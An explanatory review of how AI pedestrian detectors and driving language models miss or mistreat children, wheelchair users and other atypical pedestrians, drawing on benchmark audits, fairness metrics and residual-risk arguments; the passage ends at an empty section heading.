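# Who is left at risk when AI perception systems are trained and tested on typical people

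## How a perception system comes to fail some people more often than others

A perception system turns readings from cameras, radar or other sensors into a description of what is nearby, such as a person or a parked van. Automated vehicles, face recognition gates and the software that monitors students during online exams all depend on such systems. Engineers build most of them by machine learning, fitting a model to many thousands of examples that people have labeled and then checking it on further examples. The resulting system usually works best for people who resemble the examples. Someone who looks or moves differently may go undetected or set off a false alarm, and an average error rate can hide these failures because such people are few. The failures are most serious in driving, where a person the system misses can be killed.

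Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and moves his wheelchair by pushing it backward with his feet. He travels faster than most pedestrians, craning his neck to look behind him, and doesn't keep to a straight line. When he reaches an intersection, well-meaning strangers who misread his competence and his direction sometimes grab the chair, turn it around and push him back onto the sidewalk.

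Suppose an automated car is driving down a street that Adam is about to cross. A person is in-distribution for the car's software if he resembles the examples its developers used to train and test it closely enough that they can expect its measured performance to hold for him. Adam very likely is not. The car also has an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a worked safety argument for an automated car whose domain is clear summer daytime in a small German city, the conditions in a well-known driving dataset. That description covers weather, light and streets, but not the people walking there. On a sunny summer afternoon in that city, Adam would be inside the domain but possibly far outside the distribution, and limiting the car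 to certain weather or speeds would not keep it from meeting him.

Even a system judged safe enough to use carries some chance of harm, called residual risk. Salay and colleagues treat the permitted probability of a crash caused by misperception as a "risk budget" and divide it among hazardous situations, such as a stopped car ahead or a left turn across traffic. They reserve a share for crashes that their list of situations does not cover. Because they divide the budget by situation, a car can stay within it while most of the remaining risk falls on a small group of people.

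### From the sensor to the brakes

An automated vehicle responds to a pedestrian by repeating a series of steps many times a second. Sensors record the scene. A detector draws a box around each thing it recognizes and assigns it a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from successive images into one moving object with a position and a speed. A predictor forecasts where that object will be over the next few seconds, a planner uses the forecast to choose a path and a speed, and the brakes carry out the plan. Some newer designs combine several of these steps in a single network, where failures can still occur and are harder to locate.

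Unusual appearance first causes problems in the detector. A person sitting low in a wheelchair covers less of the image than a standing adult and is more easily hidden by a parked car. If the detector's training images show mostly upright walkers, it may give a seated figure a low score or none. Unusual movement causes problems from the tracker onward. A tracker looks for the next box near the spot to which the last few point, so an erratic path can break the track. Adam's way of traveling matters most in the predictor. If wheelchair users in its training data nearly always move in the direction they face, then even with a perfect detector, it may forecast that Adam will return to the sidewalk when he is facing the sidewalk but rolling backward into the road.

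Missing an object in a single image seldom leads to a crash, because the tracker keeps following the object through short gaps in detection. Salay and colleagues calculated how many misses it would take for one automated driving system, with a laser-based detector, to hit a stopped car. The detector ran ten times a second, and the car's top speed was 40 km/h. The tracker dropped an object only after nine misses in a row. In the worst case, a collision then became unavoidable after another 0.48 seconds without braking, or five more images, so a crash required at least 14 misses.

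The chance of a failed approach depends on whether the misses are independent. An approach at top speed lasts 55 images. In uncrowded scenes the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of images, which Salay and colleagues raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 images is about 1 in 87,000. But if they have a lasting cause, such as a shape unlike anything in the training data, and the detector misses a given object in every image or in none, then the same 6.7% means that about one approach in 15 fails. Nobody has measured that last figure, which comes from arithmetic alone. Salay and colleagues also warn that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, in which case their calculation no longer applies.

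The figure of 14 applies to a stopped car and one particular system, and a pedestrian stepping off a curb may leave far less time. But the same reasoning applies, so a miss rate per image can understate the danger to someone who looks unusual, because it does not measure how long the misses last.

### Choices that decide who is typical

A dataset can leave people out without anyone deciding to, because who appears in it depends a good deal on where a team collects its images. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. They could compare skin tones only in the set from the United States, because the three European sets contained too few dark-skinned people. Fog and snow were too rare in all four sets to study. Of the 20,115 people they labelled by age, 591 were children.

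Researchers also need a label for a group before they can count a system's errors on it. Li and colleagues used attributes that an annotator can judge from a picture: male or female, child or adult, light or dark skin. If Adam had appeared in one of those images, they would have counted him as an adult man without recording that he used a wheelchair.

Labeling conventions can also affect whether a person counts as detected. A detection normally counts as correct only if its box closely matches the one a human annotator drew. Usually, the area the two boxes share must be more than half of the total area they cover. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) notes that one popular image collection generally leaves a suitcase or umbrella outside the person's box, while a large driving dataset often includes it. Whether the annotator's box includes a person's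 wheelchair can likewise determine whether a detection counts as correct.

Researchers then filter out some of the people in their data. Li and colleagues followed common practice and kept only the "reasonable subset", people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them. Wilson and colleagues kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about the skin tone of smaller figures. Both had good reasons, but a height filter drops children sooner than adults, and seated people sooner than standing ones, because a person's height in pixels shrinks with distance. A child 1.1 meters tall falls below 50 pixels at about 63% of the distance at which a 1.75-meter adult does. Treviranus describes a blunter version, in which analysts "clean" their data by deleting outliers as noise, and people with disabilities are often among those outliers.

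Training also favors groups with more examples. It adjusts a model to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are, summed over all the examples. Most loss functions give every example equal weight. In the data that Wilson and colleagues used, lighter-skinned pedestrians outnumbered darker-skinned ones by about 3.5 to 1, so they could have up to 3.5 times as much influence on the total. If a group makes up 2% of the examples, everyone else has up to 49 times its influence.

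After training, someone must set the confidence threshold, the score a detection has to reach before the system acts on it. A low threshold helps a car detect more people but also makes it brake for shadows. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, explain that confident errors create hazards, while a system that is unsure too often becomes less available. A developer who chooses the threshold based on overall results fits it mostly to the majority. If the detector gives lower scores to people who look unlike those in its training data, using the same threshold for everyone will miss more of them.

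Finally, a system must pass an acceptance test before release. If the test includes no wheelchair users, the rate at which the system misses them is unknown. Including only a handful helps little. Wilson and colleagues had 100 darker-skinned people in their validation images, and calculated that a detection score for that group, on a scale from 0 to 1, was accurate only to within 0.17. They would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people to confirm a gap of 0.05 between the two groups.

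### Measuring the gap

The miss rate is the share of people present whom a detector fails to find. For a group $g$, let $TP_g$ be the number of its members whom the detector finds and $FN_g$ the number it misses:

$$MR_g = \frac{FN_g}{TP_g + FN_g}$$

The equal opportunity difference compares two groups by the share of people correctly detected. With B as the group of concern and A as everyone else:

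$$EOD = \frac{TP_B}{TP_B + FN_B} - \frac{TP_A}{TP_A + FN_A} = MR_A - MR_B$$

A negative value means the detector finds members of B less often, and the size of the number is the gap in miss rates.

A false alarm is the opposite error: the system flags a person or event that it should not have flagged. Where $FP_g$ counts the false alarms in a group and $TN_g$ the cases that the system rightly left alone, the false alarm rate is:

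$$FPR_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g + TN_g}$$

Comparing false alarm rates across groups works well for a face recognition gate, where each wrongly flagged traveler belongs to some group, but a pedestrian detector's false alarm can be a box drawn around a mailbox, which has no age or skin tone. Li and colleagues, who left this measure out, ran into another problem. After they filtered out small and hidden pedestrians, some of what remained under "not a pedestrian" was in fact people, so a correct detection could have counted as a false alarm.

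An overall rate can conceal a great deal. In an invented example, 2% of 10,000 pedestrians belong to group B, and a software update improves detection for most people.

| | People | Missed before update | Missed after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 98 (1%) | 49 (0.5%) |
| Group B | 200 | 40 (20%) | 50 (25%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 138 (1.38%) | 99 (0.99%) |

Before the update, B makes up 2% of the pedestrians and 29% of the misses. Afterward it makes up 51% of the misses, and the equal opportunity difference goes from −19 to −24.5 percentage points. Yet the overall miss rate has fallen by more than a quarter, and a company that requires an overall rate below 1% would reject the old version and release the new one. The new version misses 49 fewer people outside B, and each percentage point added to B's miss rate means two more people missed, so B's rate could have risen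 to 44.5% before total misses returned to their original number.

The update leaves 39 fewer people undetected, but it is a risk transfer, a change that lowers risk for some people, or in total, while raising it for others. The equal opportunity difference can also mislead if it is reported without the two miss rates behind it. A detector that missed 20% of the people in each group would get the best possible score, zero, while failing to find 2,000 people.

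### Three causes and their remedies

A gap in miss rates does not explain itself. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proved that the expected error for any group splits into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{variance}_g + \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g$$

The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences between them in each part. The experiments covered incomes, hospital deaths and book reviews, so applying the result to street scenes takes some interpretation, but the parts correspond fairly well to three things that can go wrong on a road.

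Variance is the part of a model's error that comes from which examples happened to be in its training data. It is large when there are few examples, and collecting more reduces it. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error falls with the number of examples $n$ roughly as $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$. More data shrinks the first term but does not change $\delta$, so a team can train on a few sets of different sizes and estimate how much further collection would reduce the error. Wilson and colleagues point out that what people call "too little data" combines statistical uncertainty with the low weight a small group gets in the loss, which can be changed without new images. When they gave more weight to errors on darker-skinned pedestrians, part of the gap closed, and precision for lighter-skinned pedestrians did not fall.

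Noise is the error that remains for even the best possible model, because the input does not contain the answer. A small, dark or half-hidden figure is hard to detect however many similar figures are in the training set. Children may be an example. Li and colleagues found that children's bounding boxes, like those of the pedestrians the detectors missed, are less than 400 pixels high and 200 wide. Size could therefore explain why detectors miss children, but so could the rarity of children in street images. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with adults of the same pixel height. Chen and colleagues show that when noise causes a gap between groups, a model can close it only with extra information or by adding error somewhere. On a road, the extra information can come from a sharper camera or another kind of sensor. Driving more slowly also helps because it gives the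 sensors more time.

Adam's trouble in the predictor is different, because it comes from a wrong assumption about behavior. In *Disability, Bias, and AI*, Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) recount an informal test in which Jutta Treviranus showed footage of a friend who travels backward in a wheelchair to several models for guiding automated vehicles. All of them would have run the friend over. Their developers told her that the models were immature and could not yet recognize wheelchairs. When she tested the improved versions, they made the same error "with greater confidence". She guessed that the models had learned which way wheelchairs normally go. This is an anecdote, without named models or error rates, and her explanation is only a guess. It is plausible, though, because a thousand more clips of people rolling forward would strengthen the learned pattern that fails here. Clips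 of people rolling backward might well help, so Whittaker and colleagues' conclusion that no amount of additional data can solve the problem seems too strong, although no one can film every unusual way of moving in advance.

Of the three parts Chen and colleagues describe, bias comes closest. In their sense, it means that the chosen type of model cannot fit both groups well, and the remedy is to change the model. One such change is to have the system check its own forecasts. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) works through an example in which a car enters an intersection out of turn while the cars around it stay put. The prediction model uses the neighboring cars as evidence and forecasts that this one will stop too. Once the car moves, the method lowers its confidence in the forecast, and the automated vehicle, traveling at 21 meters per second,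 starts to brake 47.8 meters from the stop line and needs all of that distance to stop before the intersection. At 40 km/h, stopping with the same deceleration takes about 13 meters, so such a check protects Adam only if the car has already detected him and his real direction has become clear while he is still more than 13 meters away.

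## Image benchmarks: miss rates by skin tone, age and sex

To test whether a pedestrian detector misses some groups more often than others, auditors start with street images that already have a hand-drawn box around every person. They add a group label to each box, run the detector, match its boxes to the hand-drawn ones and compare the groups' miss rates. Most audits use finished detectors from public collections, so outsiders can run them without a car or a carmaker's cooperation.

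Annotators assigned the group labels by looking at pictures. Wilson and colleagues sorted pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns, and counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. Three online workers judged each figure in the training images, and a label was kept if two of them agreed. In an early trial that included small figures, a single annotator labeled the same picture differently on different occasions. In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, two annotators separately labeled age and sex, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. The two annotators' agreement was high, between 0.80 and 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but both could still mistake a short woman for a child.

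### Skin tone and the fit of the box

Wilson and colleagues took their images from BDD100K, a large set of American driving scenes. They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or draws boxes where there are none. Eight public detectors, all trained on a general photo collection, gave these averages on the 487 people in the validation images:

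| Overlap required between the two boxes | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| Three quarters | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Average over ten levels | 59.2 | 54.6 |

Under the usual overlap requirement of one half, the results for the two groups are almost the same. The large gap appears only when a box must fit closely, so these detectors mostly found darker-skinned people but drew looser boxes around them. A loose box can still trigger the brakes and is a much less serious fault than missing someone, but it gives a poorer estimate of where the person is, which could matter when a car passes close by.

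Wilson and colleagues then tested whether the gap arose because darker-skinned pedestrians appeared more often in crowds, partly hidden by other people. Removing everyone who was partly hidden raised both groups' scores but widened the gap under the strict requirement from 11.2 to 12.5 points. Time of day did not explain the gap either. Under the same requirement, a detector trained on BDD100K itself scored 63.9 for lighter-skinned and 58.4 for darker-skinned people by day. At night it scored 41.7 for lighter-skinned and 53.2 for darker-skinned people, but only 15 darker-skinned people appeared in the night images.

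That last number points to the study's main weakness, which Wilson and colleagues worked out themselves. With $k$ detectors, $n$ people and an accepted chance $\delta$ of being wrong, they put the margin of error on a score between 0 and 1 at:

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

For one detector and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 0.17 for the 100 darker-skinned people, as mentioned earlier, and roughly 0.08 for the 387 lighter-skinned people. For all eight detectors at once, the margin for the darker-skinned group grows to about 0.23, twice the gap in the table. Running many detectors on the same 100 people adds less evidence than it seems to, because if those people happened to stand in places where they were hard to detect, every detector would miss more of them.

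The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any score between 0 and 1, so a plain comparison of miss rates needs fewer people. By the standard calculation, an audit with about 430 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 10%. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% with the same probability takes about 8,200 people in each group. These figures assume that every picture shows a different person, but consecutive frames from one drive often show the same person.

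Wilson and colleagues also tested the eight detectors on a larger sample, the 3,513 labeled figures in BDD100K's training set, which the detectors had never trained on. In an appendix, they report that the gap "did not seem to persist" there. Under the strict requirement, the scores were 62.0 for lighter skin and 62.2 for darker skin. Under the usual one, the darker-skinned group scored higher, 93.2 to 90.7. When they removed people who were partly hidden, a gap of 3.5 points reappeared under the strict requirement. They nevertheless write in the main text that the behavior persists on the larger set, which is true only of that filtered comparison.

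### A skin-tone result that changed

The study by Li and colleagues first appeared in 2023 as a preprint titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. It reported that detectors were 7.52 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned pedestrians. The press picked this up, including a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, under the headline *Children and People with Darker Skin Face Higher Street Risks*. In the later versions, lighter-skinned people are missed slightly more often, but the gap is only 0.44 points and is not significant. The revision was incomplete at first, and the introduction to *Unveiling the Blind Spots* still lists skin tone among the significant biases just before giving the figure of 0.44%.

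The people in the test set appear to be the same across versions, since the first preprint and the later versions report the same counts of images and labels. All versions test eight detectors. The results must therefore have changed because of how the team ran the detectors or scored their output, for instance the confidence threshold it used or how it matched boxes to people, but it is unclear which. The later result doesn't come from a lack of data. With 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, sampling error in the gap is about 2 points either way for the best detectors and 4 for the worst, so a difference of 7.5 points would have been detectable.

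The counts also match those of Wilson and colleagues' training set exactly, because Li and colleagues reused its skin-tone labels. Both teams therefore studied the same 3,513 people, and under the usual overlap requirement neither found darker-skinned people worse off on average. Their agreement makes the later version easier to believe, though the two studies are not independent evidence.

Li and colleagues' average combines two kinds of detector that had different results. Four were general-purpose models that recognize many kinds of object, and four were built only to detect pedestrians. The table gives their miss rates in percent. The age columns cover all four datasets, and the skin tone columns cover only BDD100K.

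| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX (general) | 12.64 | 42.47 | 5.21 | 3.80 |
| RetinaNet (general) | 14.36 | 44.33 | 8.33 | 4.44 |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 5.24 | 26.06 | 5.91 | 3.30 |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 5.12 | 26.57 | 5.21 | 3.04 |
| ALFNet (pedestrian) | 36.62 | 53.47 | 42.55 | 43.98 |
| CSP (pedestrian) | 37.74 | 50.42 | 61.38 | 64.77 |
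| MGAN (pedestrian) | 33.58 | 46.53 | 52.94 | 54.88 |
| PRNet (pedestrian) | 44.69 | 61.25 | 59.65 | 59.44 |
| Average | 23.75 | 43.89 | 30.15 | 29.71 |

All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by an average of 2.5 points, and the difference was significant for three of them. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The overall difference of 0.44 is small because these differences partly cancel out, and it would change with a different choice of eight detectors. The pedestrian detectors also missed between 42% and 65% of large, clearly visible figures, so they are a poor guide to any system a carmaker would install.

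Tests on newer images have given conflicting results. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) presents a test set of 32,000 images labeled for perceived skin tone and other attributes, and reports that detection models perform unevenly across groups. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, ran DETR, a transformer-based detector, on those images. Over the full set, it did best on the lightest skin and worst on the darkest. But when they kept only images in which all the labeled people had the same skin tone, so that they could assign false detections to a group, DETR did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. This filter changes the mix of scenes, including how many people appear in each image, so the difference between skin tones probably has a lot to do with the scenes.

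In principle, a simulator can hold the scene fixed. When Pathiraja and colleagues placed computer-generated pedestrians in the driving simulator Carla, skin tone made little difference. But they used only one figure for each tone, and the figures were almost fully clothed, so this is weak evidence too. Together, the benchmarks do not support a general claim that detectors overlook darker-skinned pedestrians, though a particular system could still have such a gap.

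### Children

The evidence on children is much stronger. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labeled 589 people in a set of urban photographs and used the published output of 33 detectors. Twenty-seven of the detectors, including all of the 24 best, missed children more often than adults. The average difference was about 4 percentage points, or 7 among the best 24. Only about 41 of the labeled people (7%) were children. The significance test ($p = 0.043$) compares detectors with one another, so it is weak evidence that another 41 children would give the same result. Most of the detectors also predate deep learning, and Brandão labeled every image himself.

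Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 591 children and 19,524 adults. On average, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. Every detector did worse on children, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

The average understates the relative gap between children and adults in the best detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children, so a child was about five times as likely to go undetected. For PRNet, the weakest of the eight overall, the ratio was 1.4. Brandão found a milder version of this pattern, with a ratio of 1.3 across all methods and 1.83 for the best one. Pedestrian detection seems to have improved faster for adults than for children.

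A small age gap alone is no reason to prefer a weaker detector. CSP has the smallest gap of the eight detectors, 12.68 points, and would rank first on equal opportunity difference alone, but it misses half of all children, nearly twice the share that Faster R-CNN misses. Brandão argues that a company could reasonably choose the best detector in his study despite its wide age gap, because it found more children than the next-best method. The choice is harder when the detector that finds more people overall finds fewer children.

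Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance between 591 children and 19,524 adults in the test set had distorted the result. When they discarded 80% of the adults at random, the gap in miss rates hardly changed; for Faster R-CNN it went from 20.82 to 20.77 points. The adult miss rate was therefore stable. The check can't show whether detectors miss children because the training data included too few of them, since the team changed only the test set.

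### Does size explain it?

Li and colleagues think children are probably missed more often because they appear smaller in the image. Brandão tried to separate age from size by including only people who were mostly visible and tall enough in the image to count as near the camera, and children were still missed more often. But this doesn't fully separate the two, because the children who meet the minimum height are still shorter on average than the adults who do.

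Pathiraja and colleagues came closer to the needed comparison of children and adults at equal pixel height. In the Carla simulator, they filled a town with one type of pedestrian, repeated the run with another, and varied the fog. DETR was worse at detecting small bodies throughout. The largest difference in average recall, the share of people found, was 9.45 points in clear air and 3.24 in fog at 75% intensity, where DETR found fewer people of every size. The difference in DETR's confidence disappeared for simulated pedestrians close to the car, which is consistent with size in the image being the cause. Brandão suggests that the way real children move, such as running, crouching or bending down to pick something up, may also play a part.

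Even if size explained the whole gap, so that the detector missed children no more often than adults who look equally small, children would still be worse off. Suppose a detector finds people once they are 50 pixels tall, and an adult appears that tall in the camera image from 60 meters away. By the proportions given earlier, it would find a 1.1-meter child at about 38 meters. A car traveling at 50 km/h covers the difference in 1.6 seconds, so the driver or the software has that much less time to react to the child. Developers can predict this loss from the camera's resolution and act before anyone is hurt, so size does little to excuse the gap, even though it helps to explain it.

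### Women, darkness and rain

Differences between men and women are small. The detectors Li and colleagues tested missed 21.52% of women and 20.32% of men, a difference that was not significant, and Brandão found a similar result. Miss rates for men and women were about the same by day. At night, the detectors missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The study does not identify the cause. The women may have looked smaller in the night images or worn clothing with less contrast, and an auditor could check both.

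Detectors miss both children and adults more often at night, and they still miss children more often than adults. The average miss rate for children rose from 41.25% by day to 63.20% at night, while the rate for adults rose from 18.80% to 37.72%. The gap grew from 22.45 to 25.48 points, which Li and colleagues read as bias that increases in the dark, but the ratio between the two rates fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The published percentages imply that only 71 of the children appeared at night, so each detector's night-time miss rate for children is uncertain by more than 10 points either way. The gap widened at night for five detectors and narrowed for three. The five included all four general detectors, whose gaps grew by 6 to 14 points, so the widening may well be real for the more capable models.

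The rain results rest on even fewer children. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which fits a group of about 20. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues note that three detectors no longer show a significant age gap in rain and suggest that rain may reduce bias, but with so few children, a real gap can easily fail to reach significance. The paper's conclusion about contrast also changed between versions. The earlier version says that low contrast makes things worse for women and children, while the later one finds no clear pattern in overall performance.

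### Training remedies

In their reweighting experiment, Wilson and colleagues multiplied the loss for each darker-skinned person by 2, 3, 5 or 10, and trained the detector ten times at each setting. With a weight of 3, the strict score for darker-skinned people rose from 53.5 to 58.3, close to the 59.8 for lighter-skinned people before reweighting. Larger weights brought no further gain.

The gap closed less than this suggests, because scores for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4. One possible reason is that the reweighting gave people more weight relative to cars and background, which would improve detection of pedestrians in general. The strict gap narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 points, but scores for the darker-skinned group varied by 2 to 3 points between training runs, so the experiment is only weak evidence that reweighting makes a detector more equal.

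Balanced data would be the more direct fix, but Brandão notes that street images in which age and sex are recognizable raise privacy problems, and that some countries may restrict photographs of children. Li and colleagues propose, but did not test, brightening dark images before detection or training on brightened and darkened copies of pictures of children. Brighter images would presumably help most where darkness is the problem, but they would not make a distant child appear larger.

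Reweighting needs the same group labels as an audit, and Li and colleagues considered disability too hard to label consistently from a vehicle's camera.

### From single images to a moving car

Brandão writes that a pedestrian whom the perception system misses will most likely be hit, but he also points out that a car gets many images of the same person. Faster R-CNN's 26% miss rate for children is far more dangerous if it misses the same children in every image than if it misses different children from one image to the next, and separate photographs cannot show which it does. None of these audits records whether a car would have braked or whether anyone was hurt.

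Miss rates also depend on the confidence threshold, so a carmaker running one of these detectors could get quite different rates. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter noted that carmakers don't disclose which detection systems they use, so outsiders can't check their rates.

Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares lidar-based and camera-based detectors. The lidar-based detectors found a larger share of pedestrians, and their success depended less on distance. If detectors miss more children than adults mainly because children look small from far away, lidar should narrow the gap. This is a reasonable guess, but the comparison did not separate pedestrians by age.

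### Newer detectors and language models that drive

Little recent work on camera detectors can be compared with the 2023 figures. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analyzes detection by pose and occlusion. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which describes a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, says that the usual models still generalize poorly to children and that traditional datasets lack age labels. This suggests that the problem persists, but the paper makes these claims as part of its argument for a new detector and gives no miss rate for the old ones.

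Some developers now use general-purpose language models, or vision-language models that also accept images, to decide what a car should do. These models can treat people unequally even after detecting them. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, using 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a sentence about the pedestrian's sex, age, disability or another trait, changed nothing else, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

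Three of the models nearly always stopped. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose sex the text did not mention, 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralyzed. All four models stopped less often for paralyzed pedestrians, though Llama-3.1 still stopped for 95% of them. A text in which a paralyzed pedestrian starts to cross is odd, and a model may predict that the person will not move. That would explain some of the drop without any prejudice, but the prediction would still be dangerous for someone in a powered wheelchair.

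Yoldas and colleagues had each vision-language model classify the pedestrian's traits, then compared its stopping decisions across those classifications. They used only scenes that the model had already rated as showing a person who meant to cross and requiring the car to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of the people it classified as having the fairest skin and for none of those it classified as having dark skin. SPHINX chose to stop for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. As with the detectors, the direction of the difference depends on the model. These differences may also reflect the scenes, as Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge, because they could not change one trait and keep the photograph the same. The low stopping rates are a more basic problem. The medians ran from 1% to 30% in scenes the models themselves had rated as requiring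 a stop, so none of these models should be allowed to drive, whatever their bias.

The tests used still images and mostly small models that were given no examples, so the rates don't carry over to a car on the road. The tests do show a gap that no detection audit would find. Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal traits from the scene description before the model decides, since the models on average chose to stop more often without this information. The model that wrote the descriptions had mentioned pedestrians' sex 258 times unprompted. Removing sex or skin tone has no downside, but removing disability could do harm, because a planner may need information such as that a pedestrian is blind, or that the man in the wheelchair is rolling backward into the road.

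## Posture, gait and mobility aids: benchmark and simulation studies

Audits by age or skin tone are small because a person has to judge every picture. Posture is easier to label because some datasets already mark each person's joints, and a program can work out posture from those marks. *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, by Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, uses posture labels made this way to compare miss rates across 194,909 pedestrians, nearly ten times as many as in the largest age audit.

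The images come from 31 cities in 12 European countries. For every pedestrian taller than 60 pixels, the dataset gives 17 body points, such as knees and wrists, whether each point is hidden, and which way the body faces. Khoshkdahan and colleagues derived their labels from these points. A person's legs count as "non-aligned" if either knee bends by more than 12 degrees, or if the legs spread from the hips by more than 10 degrees without crossing lower down. Everyone else has "aligned" legs, straight and close together, which usually means standing still. An arm counts as bent if the forearm turns at least 90 degrees away from the line of the upper arm. People within 60 degrees of facing the car are in front view, those within 60 degrees of facing directly away are in back view, and the rest are in side view.

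The team tested eight detectors: five built for pedestrians, two sizes of the general-purpose detector YOLOv12, and a copy of the smaller YOLOv12 with extra training on pedestrians. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, they missed 22.5% of people on average. In each row below, the detectors missed the first group more often.

| Comparison | Gap in miss rate (points) | Effect size (Cohen's h) |
|---|---|---|
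| Legs aligned vs. non-aligned | 6.8 | 0.16 |
| Arms straight vs. bent | 4.9 | 0.12 |
| Side view vs. front view | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| Side view vs. back view | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden vs. visible | 21.1 | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden vs. visible | 12.2 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden vs. visible | 4.7 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

With this many people, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so the effect size is more informative. For two miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is:

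$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right|$$

The formula gives more weight to gaps between low rates, so going from 1% to 6% gives 0.29 and going from 45% to 50% gives 0.10. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The gaps for legs, arms and viewing angle are all below 0.2, while hiding the lower body has roughly a medium effect. Someone whose knees are hidden behind a parked car usually has hidden ankles too, so the figures for single joints overlap and can't be added together.

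The side-view gap matters more than its size suggests because people crossing the road ahead of a car appear in side view, while people walking along the sidewalk mostly appear in front or back view. The published averages imply that the detectors missed about 25.5% of people in side view, 22.5% in front view and 19.2% in back view, so they did worst on the people most likely to be in the car's path. Distance does not explain this, because the gaps between side view and the front and back views were each more than a percentage point wider among pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, who are mostly closer to the car.

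The threshold affected miss rates more than posture did. The small general YOLOv12 missed 5.9% of people when every box counted and 62.0% at a threshold of 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, missed 1.2% and 10.8%, and its gaps stayed small. At the 0.75 threshold, extra training on pedestrian images cut the small YOLOv12's leg gap from 12.6 to 6.8 points but widened its gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5.

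Too few examples can't explain every gap, because the detectors found people with straight arms less often than people with bent arms, even though three quarters of the people had straight arms. The common cause may be a narrower outline, which aligned legs, straight arms and a side view all produce, but the study does not test this. The leg label is also uncertain, because someone striding toward the camera bends their knees mostly along the line of sight, and their legs can look straight in a flat image.

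This study measures ordinary variation in pose, not disability, and its labels don't record whether a person used a mobility aid such as a wheelchair, walker, cane or scooter. Its categories would also be misleading for wheelchair users, because a seated person has bent knees and would usually be counted as "non-aligned", along with people walking, whom the detectors find more often.

### Why mobility aids are scarce in road data

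*X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) says in one place that people with disabilities are "entirely absent" from large vision datasets and in another that they are poorly represented. The second claim is easier to believe, since a camera car that records for months will pass some wheelchair users, even if no one labels them.

People who use mobility aids are also rare in the situations that matter most. If one pedestrian in 500 used a wheelchair, a set of 194,909 people would include about 390 wheelchair users. If one in 20 of them appeared at an intersection at night, there would be only about 20 such cases, too few to measure a miss rate with any precision. Recruiting people for staged recordings is expensive, and Zhang and colleagues add that privacy concerns keep researchers from sharing what they record. Earlier detectors for mobility aids were mostly built and tested in small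 settings, such as a single hospital.

These people still travel in traffic, although they are rare in the data. In *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the American advocacy group Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, Moura (2022) points out that wheelchair users often have to travel in the road because a sidewalk is damaged, has no curb cut or is covered in snow. A camera car that filmed mainly in summer on well-kept streets would miss many of these situations.

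### Simulated wheelchair and cane users

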